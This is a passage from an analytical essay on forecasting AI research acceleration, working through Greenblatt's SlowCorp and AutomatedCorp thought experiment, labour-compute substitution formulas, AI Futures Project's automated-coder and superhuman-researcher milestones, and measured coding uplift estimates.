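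Start-up time is a better reason to doubt that the steps match. Someone who needs two days to get to know a project loses 40% of a five-day week but less than 1% of a working year. Greenblatt suggests ignoring this lost time or giving SlowCorp's staff two weeks with the same total compute. For the same reason, fifty years of work may achieve more than 50 times as much as one year, but Greenblatt expects the effect to be larger for the one-week company.

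The two steps also change staff quality differently. SlowCorp has nobody better than today's median researcher, so it loses the people who probably matter most. AutomatedCorp starts with some excellent researchers and gains many more. If a few people choose the direction for everyone else, losing them could slow research more than adding others like them would speed it up. Greenblatt could have made the steps more alike by giving AutomatedCorp some researchers far better than any human, but wanted to keep the example within the human range.

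### When labour and compute are in balance

AI companies can spend money on either staff or chips, so they may already have a sensible balance of the two. Greenblatt compares combining staff and chips to growing wheat with land and water. A farm would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of the water, but would gain little with 100 times as much. If AI research is similar, SlowCorp's lack of labour would hurt it much more than AutomatedCorp's extra labour would help AutomatedCorp.

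The size of this effect depends on how easily labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Economists measure this with σ, which Kwa also used for code and other research work. If labour and compute matter equally at NormalCorp, and total compute stays fixed, then

research pace = [0.5·n^ρ + 0.5]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here n is the amount of labour relative to NormalCorp's. With Greenblatt's penalties for extra workers, each step changes labour about 160-fold: 50-fold from speed and a little over threefold from numbers. Leaving skill aside, the formula gives these results:

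| σ | NormalCorp's advantage over SlowCorp | AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (labour can't replace compute) | 160x | none |
| 0.83 | 23x | 7x |
| 1 | 13x | 13x |
| 2.58 | 3x | 55x |

The two steps match only if σ is 1. If σ is below 1, Greenblatt's first premise could be right and the gain from automation could still be less than 10x. If σ is above 1, SlowCorp would do fairly well and AutomatedCorp would do better than Greenblatt expects.

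The 0.83 corresponds to a formula discussed in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. Under that formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would make software progress only about 30 times as fast.

The 2.58 is an estimate from Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They measured how much compute per employee rose at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. But when they replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, their estimate of σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0. The same data therefore support both the top and bottom rows of the table, depending on the economic model. The data also include only 27 observations, and Whitfill and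 Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute.

Greenblatt doubts that the balance between compute and staff matters much. The compute available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, so research doesn't seem to require compute per worker to stay within a narrow range. Companies also can't hire people who are much faster or much better than their current staff, so human speed and skill may be far from ideal for today's number of chips.

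A commenter objected that near-frontier experiments may be the scarce resource. As the largest models have grown, so have the experiments needed to improve them, and the number of useful experiments has risen much less than the number of chips. The commenter doubted that researchers could have developed reasoning models by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2.

Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. This might mean training the final model with a thousandth of the compute, a loss equivalent to a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter thought the strategy plausible. At 20 times the normal pace of progress, the company would make up those four years in under three months, but at 3 times it would need well over a year.

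Labour may be able to replace some compute. On Patel's podcast, Greenblatt said that plentiful compute lets researchers make progress despite faulty code and badly chosen settings. More careful researchers could therefore learn as much from fewer chips. It is unclear how much compute they could save, and another commenter on the original post expected the benefits of thinking longer about each experiment to fall steeply.

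### The slow aliens

Greenblatt also gives a general argument for treating the two steps alike. It involves imagined aliens who are 50 times slower than people and whose AI researchers are only as good as our median ones, but who have about as much compute as we do. Their ordinary companies would be much like SlowCorp, and their version of AutomatedCorp would be much like our NormalCorp. If Greenblatt's first premise is right, faster workers would help these ordinary companies a lot, even if some of the aliens argued that the companies already had a sensible balance of labour and chips. Unless we have reason to think our position differs from theirs, we should expect a similar gain from our own next step.

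This is a good reply to anyone who argues only from companies' balanced spending, because the aliens' companies would have balanced theirs too. It is weaker against evidence about the value of extra labour. If σ is 0.83, the aliens would gain 23x and we would gain 7x, so the gain depends heavily on where we are. Greenblatt accepts that experiments could settle this. He also accepts that returns must eventually fall, for example once researchers always know which experiment is best to run next, but nobody has shown that we are close to that point.

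### A SlowCorp that had time to adapt

Another commenter asked what a researcher at SlowCorp would do with 625,000 chips. Training a large model normally takes more than a week, so SlowCorp couldn't finish an ordinary training run. The commenter argued that today's methods suit today's ratio of labour to compute, and that a company can't replace them quickly. Compute has grown ten-million-fold, but researchers have had years to adjust.

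If researchers had always been this slow, SlowCorp would have better methods. It would spread its training runs over far more chips and finish them in a day, and it would have automated much of the work of choosing settings. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by much less than a SlowCorp that had to start with today's methods. AutomatedCorp doesn't have the same problem, because its staff have 50 working years to adapt.

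This objection is persuasive because it concerns the first premise, which is appealing in large part because we imagine people in a hopeless situation. If unsuitable methods caused half of a tenfold disadvantage (a factor of √10), the comparison would support a speedup of only about 3x. The commenter found an adapted SlowCorp too hard to imagine and had no estimate for it.

A different commenter proposed a second version, SlowCorp-v2, in which every company has the same 200,000 chips for 50 calendar years. SlowCorp's staff work one four-hour session a year, NormalCorp's work one month a year, and AutomatedCorp's work all the time. Total compute is the same as in the original version, and SlowCorp's staff work about the same number of hours, but their experiments can run for months between sessions. The commenter expected SlowCorp-v2 to achieve much more than the original SlowCorp, because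 ten times as many chips usually can't finish a training run ten times as fast. They still expected it to achieve far less than AutomatedCorp.

Greenblatt had already asked readers to ignore such differences, and suggested they imagine that SlowCorp has 10 million chips that each run 50 times as fast. The commenter agreed in principle but couldn't set the intuition aside. If other readers can't either, their guesses about SlowCorp partly reflect the difficulty of running experiments quickly, and are weaker evidence about the value of labour.

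### AutomatedCorp's speed, numbers and compute

Greenblatt based AutomatedCorp's speed and number of workers roughly on *AI 2027*'s estimates for superhuman AI researchers (SARs). But AutomatedCorp's 50x speed includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock, as well as gains from better coordination and from giving easy tasks to weaker models. Without the factor of 3, it would be about 17x. Kokotajlo and Lifland's SAR definition requires 30x without counting the extra hours, so AutomatedCorp's workers are too slow to meet it.

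AutomatedCorp runs more agents than OpenBrain's 50,000 because it uses 20% of its compute for them, while OpenBrain uses 5%. At both companies, each agent gets about 10 chips. On 5% of its compute, AutomatedCorp could run only 50,000 agents, or 12.5 for each NormalCorp employee, well short of the 30 that the SAR definition requires.

Greenblatt makes some other favourable assumptions. The example takes place some time after AI first automates the research, because the first AIs able to do the work may be slower and fewer. It also assumes that the company has overcome the problem of copies thinking alike, and that experiments have come to need so little compute that 100 chips can train a model roughly as good as GPT-4 in a week. The company's 8 million remaining chips could do 80,000 such runs at once, so having one chip per worker is less restrictive than it sounds.

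Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates provide a rough check on the 20x. Their figures imply exponents of about 0.6 for speed and 0.32 for copies, so

50^0.6 × 50^0.32 ≈ 10.5 × 3.5 ≈ 37

This 37x is nearly twice Greenblatt's guess, without counting any gain from better staff. Their 2.5x for making everyone as good as the best researcher would raise it to about 92x. The 37x is also above the limit of about 30x in the formula that Forethought discusses, so the exponents and that formula can't both be right for a workforce this large.

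Part of the gap comes from how the two approaches treat extra workers. Kokotajlo and Lifland's exponent for copies already accounts for the shortage of compute. If the extra workers instead count as a threefold increase in speed, as Greenblatt's penalty implies, total labour rises 160-fold, which gives about 21x (160^0.6). The value of night work matters nearly as much. If the extra hours were worth nothing, the original calculation would give about 19x. Both results are close to 20x, but neither includes the gain from better staff.

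On Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures, NormalCorp would speed up by only 2.5x if its 4,000 employees all became as good as the best but still worked at human speed. The rest of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from the speed and numbers Greenblatt gives it. The example supports the claim that a workforce this fast and numerous would greatly accelerate research, but it gives no reason to expect that AIs as good as the best researchers would be that fast or numerous.

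### Experiments that vary labour

Companies could test the symmetry premise by changing the amount of labour while keeping compute fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and experiment compute research teams get. This would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI labour in place of human labour to reduce the cost. A still cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

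In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) similarly propose giving researchers random compute budgets. They also want to test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which is directly relevant to the dispute about near-frontier experiments. But only a few companies have enough chips for the largest tests, and Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments would fully settle the question.

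The managers' answers would cover one doubling, whereas AutomatedCorp exceeds NormalCorp by between five and six doublings in both the number and the speed of its staff. Experiments with AI agents could cover more of that range, because a company can vary the number of agents and, within limits, their speed. A company could also try a mild version of SlowCorp by giving a team a tenth of the usual time and ten times the usual chips. That would test the first premise, but testing the second would still require faster workers.

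## Milestones defined by replacing human staff

Greenblatt chose the speed and number of AutomatedCorp's workers. The December 2025 AI Futures Model specifies neither in its milestones, which are defined only by whether AIs could replace the people a company already employs.

An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI that could do all of a company's coding. In AI Futures Project's test, the AI replaces every human coder at a present-day company and uses 5% of the company's compute. It qualifies as an AC if the project goes as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI. The new superhuman AI researcher (SAR) must use 1% of the compute to match the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as skilled as the company's top researcher. It must also qualify as an AC with the usual 5%. The coding budget is larger because companies now spend more human labour on coding than on thinking up and choosing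 experiments.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the AC more plainly, as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Like the formal definition, this one compares AIs alone with people alone, but it has no compute limit. A company might prefer its coding AIs to its engineers even if the AIs used 15% of its chips, but it wouldn't have an AC under the formal definition, for the same reason that Lifland's "very expensive replication" wouldn't count.

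The humans in the comparison use no AI, so the bar doesn't rise as engineers get better tools. The test takes place in a present-day company, so the bar also doesn't fall as companies buy more chips. This avoids a problem with the superhuman coder (SC) milestone, which a company could reach with the same model by doubling its compute. It remains unclear who counts as a coder, since many researchers write a lot of their own code.

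Without the 30x requirements, 5% of compute is a generous budget. At OpenBrain it comes to $18,000 a day per researcher. An SC would have to split this among 30 very fast agents, while an AC could use all of it to replace one person. That person's eight-hour day would cost about $950 at the expert's rate in Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark. Even at a company with a tenth as many chips per researcher, an AC could cost nearly twice as much as the person it replaced.

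### From coding labour to research speed

The April 2025 forecast assigned a speedup to each milestone. The AI Futures Model calculates the speedup from the amount of labour, the amount of compute and the quality of research taste. It does this in several steps:

1. As AIs improve, the share of coding tasks they can do rises along an S-shaped curve. The AC arrives when the share reaches 100%. AIs also become more efficient at each task after they first become able to do it.
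2. For each task, the model adds the work of humans and AIs. It then combines all the tasks into one quantity of coding labour, L, using a formula in which extra work on one task makes up only slightly for too little work on another. A value of 1 means as much coding labour as the human staff supply without AI.
3. Extra coders bring diminishing returns, so the model converts L into its serial equivalent, L_s = L^0.5. This is the λ of 0.5 described earlier.
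4. The model combines serial coding labour with experiment compute, C, to get the rate at which the company can carry out experiments:

X = [α·C^ρ + (1 − α)·L_s^ρ]^(1/ρ)

5. Multiplying X by the company's research taste gives its research effort, which sets how fast software improves. Each further improvement needs more effort than the last.

The weight α sets how much experiment compute matters relative to coding, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. The median estimate of ρ is about −0.155, which corresponds to a σ of 0.87 in the formula used for SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp. At that value, a company with plenty of one and little of the other soon runs into a limit. The model also discounts extra compute by raising the number of chips to the power 0.65 before using it in the formula.

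Uplift to software research is the research effort with AI divided by the research effort without it, so values such as 5 or 25 are calculated rather than entered directly. The parameters still involve a lot of judgement, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of them rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

### Adding the 30x requirements back

The formula can show what the old speed and number requirements are worth. Suppose α is 0.7, experiment compute stays at its normal level (C = 1) and research taste doesn't change. AIs that exactly replace the coding staff leave research at its normal pace:

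| Coding workforce | L | L_s | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the human staff | 1 | 1 | 1x |
| 30 copies of each coder | 30 | 5.5 | 1.6x |
| Each coder 30 times as fast | 900 | 30 | 2.3x |
| Both | 27,000 | 164 | 3.2x |
| Unlimited | – | – | about 10x |

Because of the square root, one coder who works 30 times as fast is worth 900 ordinary coders working in parallel. With 30 copies of each fast coder, the total is 30 × 900, or 27,000 times the parallel labour of an AI workforce that only matches the staff. The SC must also be as skilled as the best coder, which would raise the figure further.

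That is an enormous difference in labour, though the model may cover it quickly. With Lifland's parameters, the December 2025 version put the AC in late 2030 and the SC in December 2031. (The first date is the median of many simulations and the second comes from a single run with median parameters, so the gap of about a year is approximate.)

The weight of 0.7 is only an illustration. The modellers' 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from 2x to 201x. If ρ stays at −0.155, those limits correspond to weights (α) of about 0.9 and 0.44. With 30 copies of every coder, each working 30 times as fast, research would go 1.4 times as fast at a weight of 0.9 and 10.6 times as fast at 0.44.

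One way to check the weight α is to cut experiment compute to a tenth. The formula then gives 34% of the normal pace for an α of 0.7, 26% for 0.9 and 50% for 0.44. Kokotajlo and Lifland earlier guessed 40% for a leading company, so 0.7 is a reasonable middle value, but their guess came from a handful of poll answers.

### Why coding uplift is so large at parity

Forecasters expect an AC to much more than double the coding labour of a company that still has its human coders, even though the AC only has to match them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a coding uplift of 32x at the AC in the full model's median case. Kokotajlo uses 20x in a simpler version.

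The uplift is so large because people and AIs are good at different tasks. Suppose a company has a coding project that would take its staff 95 days of routine work and 5 days of hard work. Its AIs can do the routine work almost instantly but need 100 days for the hard work. Either workforce alone would take 100 days, so the AIs just qualify as an AC. If they work together, the AIs do the routine work almost instantly, then everyone works on the hard part. They finish in a little under five days, about 21 times as fast as either alone. If the hard part had taken the staff only 3.2 days, the uplift would be 32x.

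An AI that was equally good at every task would bring an uplift of only 2x at parity. Two AIs could therefore both just qualify as ACs and differ sixteenfold in how much coding labour they add to an existing staff. The uplift comes from the model's assumptions about how AIs take over tasks, rather than from the definition or a parameter that AI Futures Project sets. In the model, by the time AIs can do the last few coding tasks, they have become extremely efficient at the first ones.

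Kokotajlo's 20x is lower because the model leaves out the use of AIs for tasks that they do less efficiently than people. A company that used AIs this way could presumably replace its coders sooner, when AIs and people working together would have a smaller advantage.

A reader of the August update objected that a speedup is the wrong kind of evidence for replacement, because if AI multiplies the output of human programmers, a company with no programmers still produces nothing, however large the multiple. The objection is right that a large uplift doesn't prove AI can replace programmers. An AI that did 97% of the coding with no human time, and couldn't do the other 3% at all, would give an uplift of about 33x, but the company would still need engineers. The model predicts replacement from uplift by assuming that the last tasks follow the same S-shaped curve as the earlier ones.

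### Parallel or serial?

In the model, a coding uplift of 32x almost certainly means 32 times as much parallel labour. AI Futures Project describes coding uplift as the speedup that AIs give to software engineers, which could suggest that each engineer would work 32 times as fast.

The August update derives the uplift from "aggregate coding labor" (L), before the model takes the square root. The model's original estimate for the start of 2026 was an uplift of 1.8x, meaning that having the AIs was like having 1.8 times as many software engineers. A note by Kokotajlo in the AI Futures Project post of December 2025 also fits this reading. With his settings at the time, the serial multiplier reached about 10x in May 2030, some months after the AC. If the uplift at the AC were 32x in serial terms, the multiplier would have passed 10x before the AC.

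An uplift of 32x is like having 32 times as many coders, or the same coders working 5.7 times as fast. With α at 0.7, this uplift makes research 1.6 times as fast. If the uplift were serial, with the same coders working 32 times as fast, research would be 2.4 times as fast.

The new SAR also has better taste. In the December model, a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Given the spread of ability the model assumes, a staff of only top researchers would get about 3.4 times as much as today's average. Multiplying this by the 1.6x from coding gives a speedup of about 5.4x. The true speedup would probably be higher, because coding AIs would have improved further by the time the SAR arrived, but even unlimited coding labour would raise it only to about 34x. The speedup could also be lower if the best researchers already choose the direction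 for everyone else, because the model averages the taste of the whole staff.

### Measured coding uplift

The highest estimate, 4x, is the geometric mean of Anthropic staff's answers to an internal survey that the company published in April 2026. The figure for September 2025 was 1.25x, but it isn't fully comparable because it is a median for some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool.

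Developers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In METR's early-2025 experiment, open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. The AIs were much weaker then, and the programmers had little practice in using them. A later METR study found speedups of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thinks these are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a randomised trial in which they might have to work without it. In a METR survey of engineers and researchers, the average self-reported speedup was about 2x.

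Epoch AI tried to measure the effect from the finished work of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' days included more than 24 hours of work by this estimate, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

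The same problem affects the eightfold increase in Anthropic's code. Kwa considers a case in which AI helps much more with low-stakes code than with high-stakes code. If low-stakes work took up 70% of coding time before AI, the eightfold increase could mean that researchers now write low-stakes code 14 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.4 times as fast. Their overall research output would be 2.4 times as high.

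Much of the extra code may be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. If AI lets someone write code in one hour that would take 25 hours by hand, and they think it worth their time, it should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as the code they would otherwise have written by hand in 25 hours. But people may also write extra code because it has become fun, in which case that minimum doesn't hold.

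Longer code for the same job probably explains only part of the increase. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa doesn't think the newer models write much longer code.

All these figures are well below 32x, but they may be on a different scale. A survey answer of 4x means that one person gets four times as much done, which is closer to working four times as fast than to having four times as many colleagues. In the model, working 4 times as fast is worth as much as having 16 times as many coders. If the survey were accurate, Anthropic would then be halfway to 32x rather than an eighth of the way there. Kokotajlo's own estimate for August was 2x, which would be equivalent to having 4 times as many coders.

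### A faster pace than the model expected

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured the overall pace of progress, using extensive access to the company. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3x to 3x. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

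Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In the most aggressive of their August forecasts, the chance of a figure that high by November was less than 4%.

The illustration helps explain why the result was so unexpected. If software accounts for half of AI progress, it must improve 2.4 times as fast for the overall pace to reach 1.7x. With α at 0.7, achieving that through coding alone would take about 1,200 times as much parallel labour, which is far beyond the AC. With α at 0.44, it would take 28 times as much. If METR's estimate is right, experiment compute may limit research less than the middle value of α implies, or AIs may already be helping a good deal to choose and interpret experiments.

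### Forecasts of the Automated Coder

The December 2025 model predicted the AC by extending METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that AIs can complete. This required guesses about how long those tasks must be before AIs can replace a whole staff and whether the trend would speed up. In August, AI Futures Project added two more methods, based on coding uplift and on the revenue of the leading AI company.

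Kokotajlo's simple uplift forecast assumes an uplift of 2x today, 20x at the AC, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. An uplift of 1x means no help from AI, so subtracting 1 leaves the part that AI adds. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC would arrive in May 2028.

The five-month figure is cautious. The Anthropic surveys imply a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 months after correcting for a model that was ahead of the usual trend. If staff exaggerate the benefit by the same proportion in every survey, the doubling time is still correct.

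Mixing the two scales would make a bigger difference. If the 2x is a serial speedup and the 20x a parallel one, the 20x target is only √20, or about 4.5x, in serial terms. The same calculation gives May 2027, a year earlier. The forecasters don't discuss this possibility in the August update, and an AC date based on survey answers depends heavily on it.

Their overall forecasts in August combined the three methods with their own judgement:

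| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible. Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029 when he forecast in December and mid-2028 when he forecast in April. All three methods gave similar dates for Kokotajlo, which is mildly reassuring, but AI Futures Project admits that the forecasters may have chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing uplift parameters for the full one.

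By November, all the forecasters at AI Futures Project expected the SAR to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Since an SAR must also be an AC, this implies an AC in 2027 or earlier. Lifland and colleagues got July or September 2027 by extending the trend in research taste, late 2027 by extending the level of automation that Anthropic reports, and mid-2028 from self-reported labour uplift. The AI Futures Model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7x, and a later date if the simulations must also match a slower pace in May 2026.

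METR's report was the most important reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors in the modelling, though they thought any errors were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusion.

### METR's simpler model

Kwa's February 2026 research note for METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, presents a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa mainly objected to the larger model's sensitivity to the trend in task length. Changing the assumption about whether that trend speeds up could move the forecast date for the AC from 2028 to 2049.

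The simpler model has no separate stage for research taste and no milestone for replacing the staff. It tracks f, the share of AI research tasks that AIs can do. People work only on the rest, so their labour on those tasks rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). If AIs do 90% of the tasks, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. The pace of research is then

research pace ∝ [H/(1 − f)]^a · C^b

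where H is human labour and C is compute. Software improves at this pace, with an allowance for improvements getting harder to find. As software and compute improve, f rises along an S-shaped curve towards 100%.

Automation never becomes complete in this model, so a company that removed its last human researchers would stop making progress, however advanced its AIs were, and an AC can't exist. The AI Futures Model avoids this by letting its curve for coding level off at 105%, on the grounds that it is unrealistic to expect people to always remain better at some important coding tasks. Kwa finds the 105% somewhat arbitrary but presents the simpler model's ceiling as a deliberately conservative assumption, not a prediction.

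The median date for 99% automation is 2032. In one respect, 99% automation is a higher bar than the AC, because it means a labour uplift of 100x, while an uplift of 32x needs only about 97%. At the growth rates Kwa assumes for January 2026, going from 97% to 99% would take 0.7 to 1.9 years, or less if research had sped up by then.

Kwa's ranges put the exponent on labour, a, between about 0.1 and 0.35, so 99% automation, a labour uplift of 100x, would make research only 1.6 to 5 times as fast. In the model, research output still reaches 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035, partly because compute also keeps growing. For the same reason, the relative importance of labour and compute has little effect on the date, which depends mostly on how quickly better AIs take over more tasks and how much harder each software improvement is to find than the last.

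## Whether the speedup is partly true by definition

In the AI Futures Model, the speedup is a result of the calculation. In the April 2025 forecast, by contrast, the two 30s in the definition of the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) go into the estimate of its speedup. This invites the objection that the 25x is partly a product of the definition:

1. The definition of the SAR sets the number of agents at 30 times the number of human researchers, and the speed of each at 30 times that of the best researcher.
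2. For AIs of a given skill, the progress multiplier rises with both numbers.
3. Two forecasters who agree about the AIs' skill, and about how research works, can therefore give the SAR different multipliers just by writing different numbers into its definition.

The first premise only restates the definition. The second is very plausible, since a company that gained nothing from extra agents could leave them idle. The conclusion follows, and the two versions of the SAR are a partial example. The December 2025 version keeps the research skill but drops both 30s, and its speedup was about 5x in the earlier illustration. Some of the difference between the two versions' speedups, however, comes from the change of model.

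But it doesn't follow that the 25x is true by definition. The objection can seem stronger than it is if one runs together three different claims:

- **A superhuman coder (SC) codes 30 times as fast as the company's best coder.** This is true by definition, as Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge when they write that coding speeds up by at least 30x "definitionally". No experiment could refute it, because an AI that coded only 20 times as fast wouldn't be an SC.
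- **SARs make research 25 times as fast.** This needs a rule for how much progress a company gets from more and faster researchers, and the rule could be wrong.
- **A company will have SARs by August 2027, as in the scenario.** This is a forecast, and it could fail even if SARs would make research exactly 25 times as fast.

### How much depends on the two 30s

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the SAR's multiplier for only one pair of numbers, but their step-by-step method implies a formula for others. With the exponents found earlier for speed and copies, it is

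multiplier ≈ speed^0.6 × copies^0.32 × 1.3

Here "copies" means the number of agents per human researcher. The factor of 1.3 is the 2.5x gain from making everyone as good as the best researcher, multiplied by about 0.52 for the loss of diversity (the geometric mean of the stated range, 0.28 to 0.95).

The table shows how the multiplier changes if the definition uses other numbers. For comparison, the middle column shows how much faster the research cycle goes if only coding speeds up, assuming coding takes half the cycle and the exponent for extra coders is also 0.32.

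| Agents per researcher, and speed of each | Research cycle, if only coding speeds up | SAR multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 agent at human speed | 1x | 1.3x |
| 3 agents at 3x | 1.6x | 3.6x |
| 10 agents at 10x | 1.9x | 11x |
| 30 agents at 30x | 2.0x | 30x |
| 100 agents at 100x | 2.0x | 90x |

The result for 30 and 30 is slightly above the published 26x because the calculation here corrects the arithmetic slip in the speed factor and uses the milder of the two diversity ranges. In every row, the AIs are as good as the company's best researcher. If each one replaced a single person and worked at human speed, research would go only 1.3 times as fast.

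Since the factors multiply, their logarithms are a natural way to divide up the 30x speedup. Speed then accounts for about 60%, copies for 32% and skill for 8%. Skill's share is small partly because it bears the whole penalty for lost diversity. If the penalty counts against copies instead, skill accounts for 27% and copies for 13%. Speed and copies together account for about 92% of the speedup in the first case and 73% in the second. These percentages are only as reliable as the exponents, which come from a handful of poll answers and a guess.

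The compute share works differently, because it limits how much compute the agents may use. Suppose a company with SARs raises the agents' share of its compute from 5% to 20% and runs four times as many of them at the same speed. The extra agents make research 1.56 times as fast. If all the other chips run experiments, experiment compute falls from 95% of the total to 80%, which slows research by 6% or 7% and leaves a net gain of about 46%.

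If the compute limit in the definition were 20% instead of 5%, but the definition still required 30 agents per researcher, each agent could use four times as much compute, so the company would reach the milestone sooner. The multiplier on that day would be slightly lower than under the 5% limit, because the company would have fewer chips left for experiments.

### Why the superhuman coder's speedup barely changes

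The objection is much weaker against the SC's 5x. Going from 10 agents at 10x speed to 100 agents at 100x speed speeds up the research cycle by less than 5%, and the other gains that make up the 5x don't depend much on the exact coding speed either. Defining the SC with more or faster coders would therefore barely raise the estimate.

An SAR does every part of the research that people do now, so only compute still limits it. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates, the shortage of compute reduces the gain from each further increase in speed but never eliminates it.

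If researchers can easily use extra code in place of other work (a σ of 1 or more in Kwa's formula), the SC's speedup might not level off, and the numbers in the SC's definition would matter a good deal too.

### Skill as a gate

Crediting skill with only 8% of the speedup sounds wrong. A million very fast copies of an AI that can't tell a good experiment from a bad one wouldn't do the work of an SAR. Speed and extra copies become valuable only once the AI can do the job, so skill is better thought of as a prerequisite than as one factor among several, and the formula applies only to AIs that meet it.

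This is right about what a company has to achieve first, and it explains why forecasters spend most of their effort on skill. But the percentages measure how much the multiplier can vary among AIs that are all good enough. Under the formula, it can be 1.3x or 30x, so someone who learns that a company has an AI as good as its best researcher still knows very little about how fast its research will go.

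The gate also isn't perfectly sharp. Cunningham and colleagues treat skill and numbers as interchangeable:

effective AI labour = C^γ × K

K is the compute that runs the AI workers, which determines how many there are, and C is their capability. The exponent γ (gamma) sets how many extra workers a given gain in capability is worth. C is e raised to the power of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On this scale, existing estimates of γ range from 0.15 to 0.3, so a gain of ten points on the index is worth as much as having 4.5 to 20 times as many copies. In August, AI Futures Project used 15 points a year as the current rate, at which a ten-point gain takes about eight months.

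Cunningham and colleagues warn that this estimate is out of date and combines two studies with different tasks and different generations of models. If the formula held without limit, a company could make up for any lack of skill by running enough copies. That seems unlikely, given that GPT-4o levelled off at ten-minute tasks however many tokens it used. Extra copies can probably make up for a small shortfall in skill but not a large one.

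### The exponents are facts about research

A definition can require 30 times as many agents, but how useful they are depends on how well research divides among workers and how much it relies on compute, neither of which the definition affects.

The same 30x speed and 30x copies can give very different multipliers. Thirty times the speed gives 2.8x under the most pessimistic answer in Kokotajlo and Lifland's Slack poll, and 30 times as many copies gives 1.5x at the bottom of their interval. Multiplied by the 1.3x for skill and diversity, the total is about 5.5x. With the poll's median answer of 14.1x and the top of the interval for copies, 6x, the total is 110x. These totals differ by a factor of 20, about as much as when changing the definition took the multiplier from 1.3x to 30x.

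If the exponent is 0.55, which Kwa takes from Greenblatt, instead of 0.6, the SAR's multiplier falls to 25x. This matches the published figure only by coincidence, but the calculation shows that a small change in the exponent matters less than the choice between 10 and 30 in the definition.

So the 25x is a claim about research that evidence could show to be wrong. The objection still partly holds, because the multiplier rises with the two 30s in the definition as long as the exponents are above zero. If both exponents were zero, the definition wouldn't matter, but SARs would speed up research by only 1.3x.

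Kokotajlo and Lifland could also say that they didn't pick the 30s freely. The 50,000 agents at 30 times human speed are their estimate of what OpenBrain's hardware could run on 5% of its compute. On this view, the definition describes the workforce they expect the company to have. The 25x is then more informative than it would be with arbitrary numbers, but it also depends on guesses about the size of the model and the number of instances per agent. An error in the number of agents would change the result fairly little. If OpenBrain could run only 25,000, the formula's 30x would fall to 24x. An error in speed would matter more, since halving the speed would lower the 30x to about 20x.

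### Stricter definitions and later dates

A company needs longer to meet a definition that requires more copies or more speed. If its progress multiplier rises over time, the multiplier will be higher when the company meets the stricter definition, even though changing the definition doesn't change the company's progress. Two forecasters with different definitions could therefore report different multipliers for the milestone and still expect exactly the same future.

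The AI Futures Model works this way. It dates the SC about a year later than the less strict Automated Coder, and the two dates are consistent.

For the SAR, the two points could be very close together. Suppose a forecaster asks for 10 agents per researcher at 10 times human speed. They supply a ninth as much labour as 30 agents per researcher at 30 times human speed. If they also need a ninth as much compute, a company with just enough compute to run the smaller workforce must cut the compute it needs per unit of labour ninefold to run the larger one. Lifland's median for the "cost and speed" gap implies that a ninefold cut takes about 4.5 months at the 2024 rate of progress. But the company's research is already going 11 times as fast, and will be going 30 times as fast by the end of the cut. If the compute needed falls faster in proportion, the whole cut takes about eight days.

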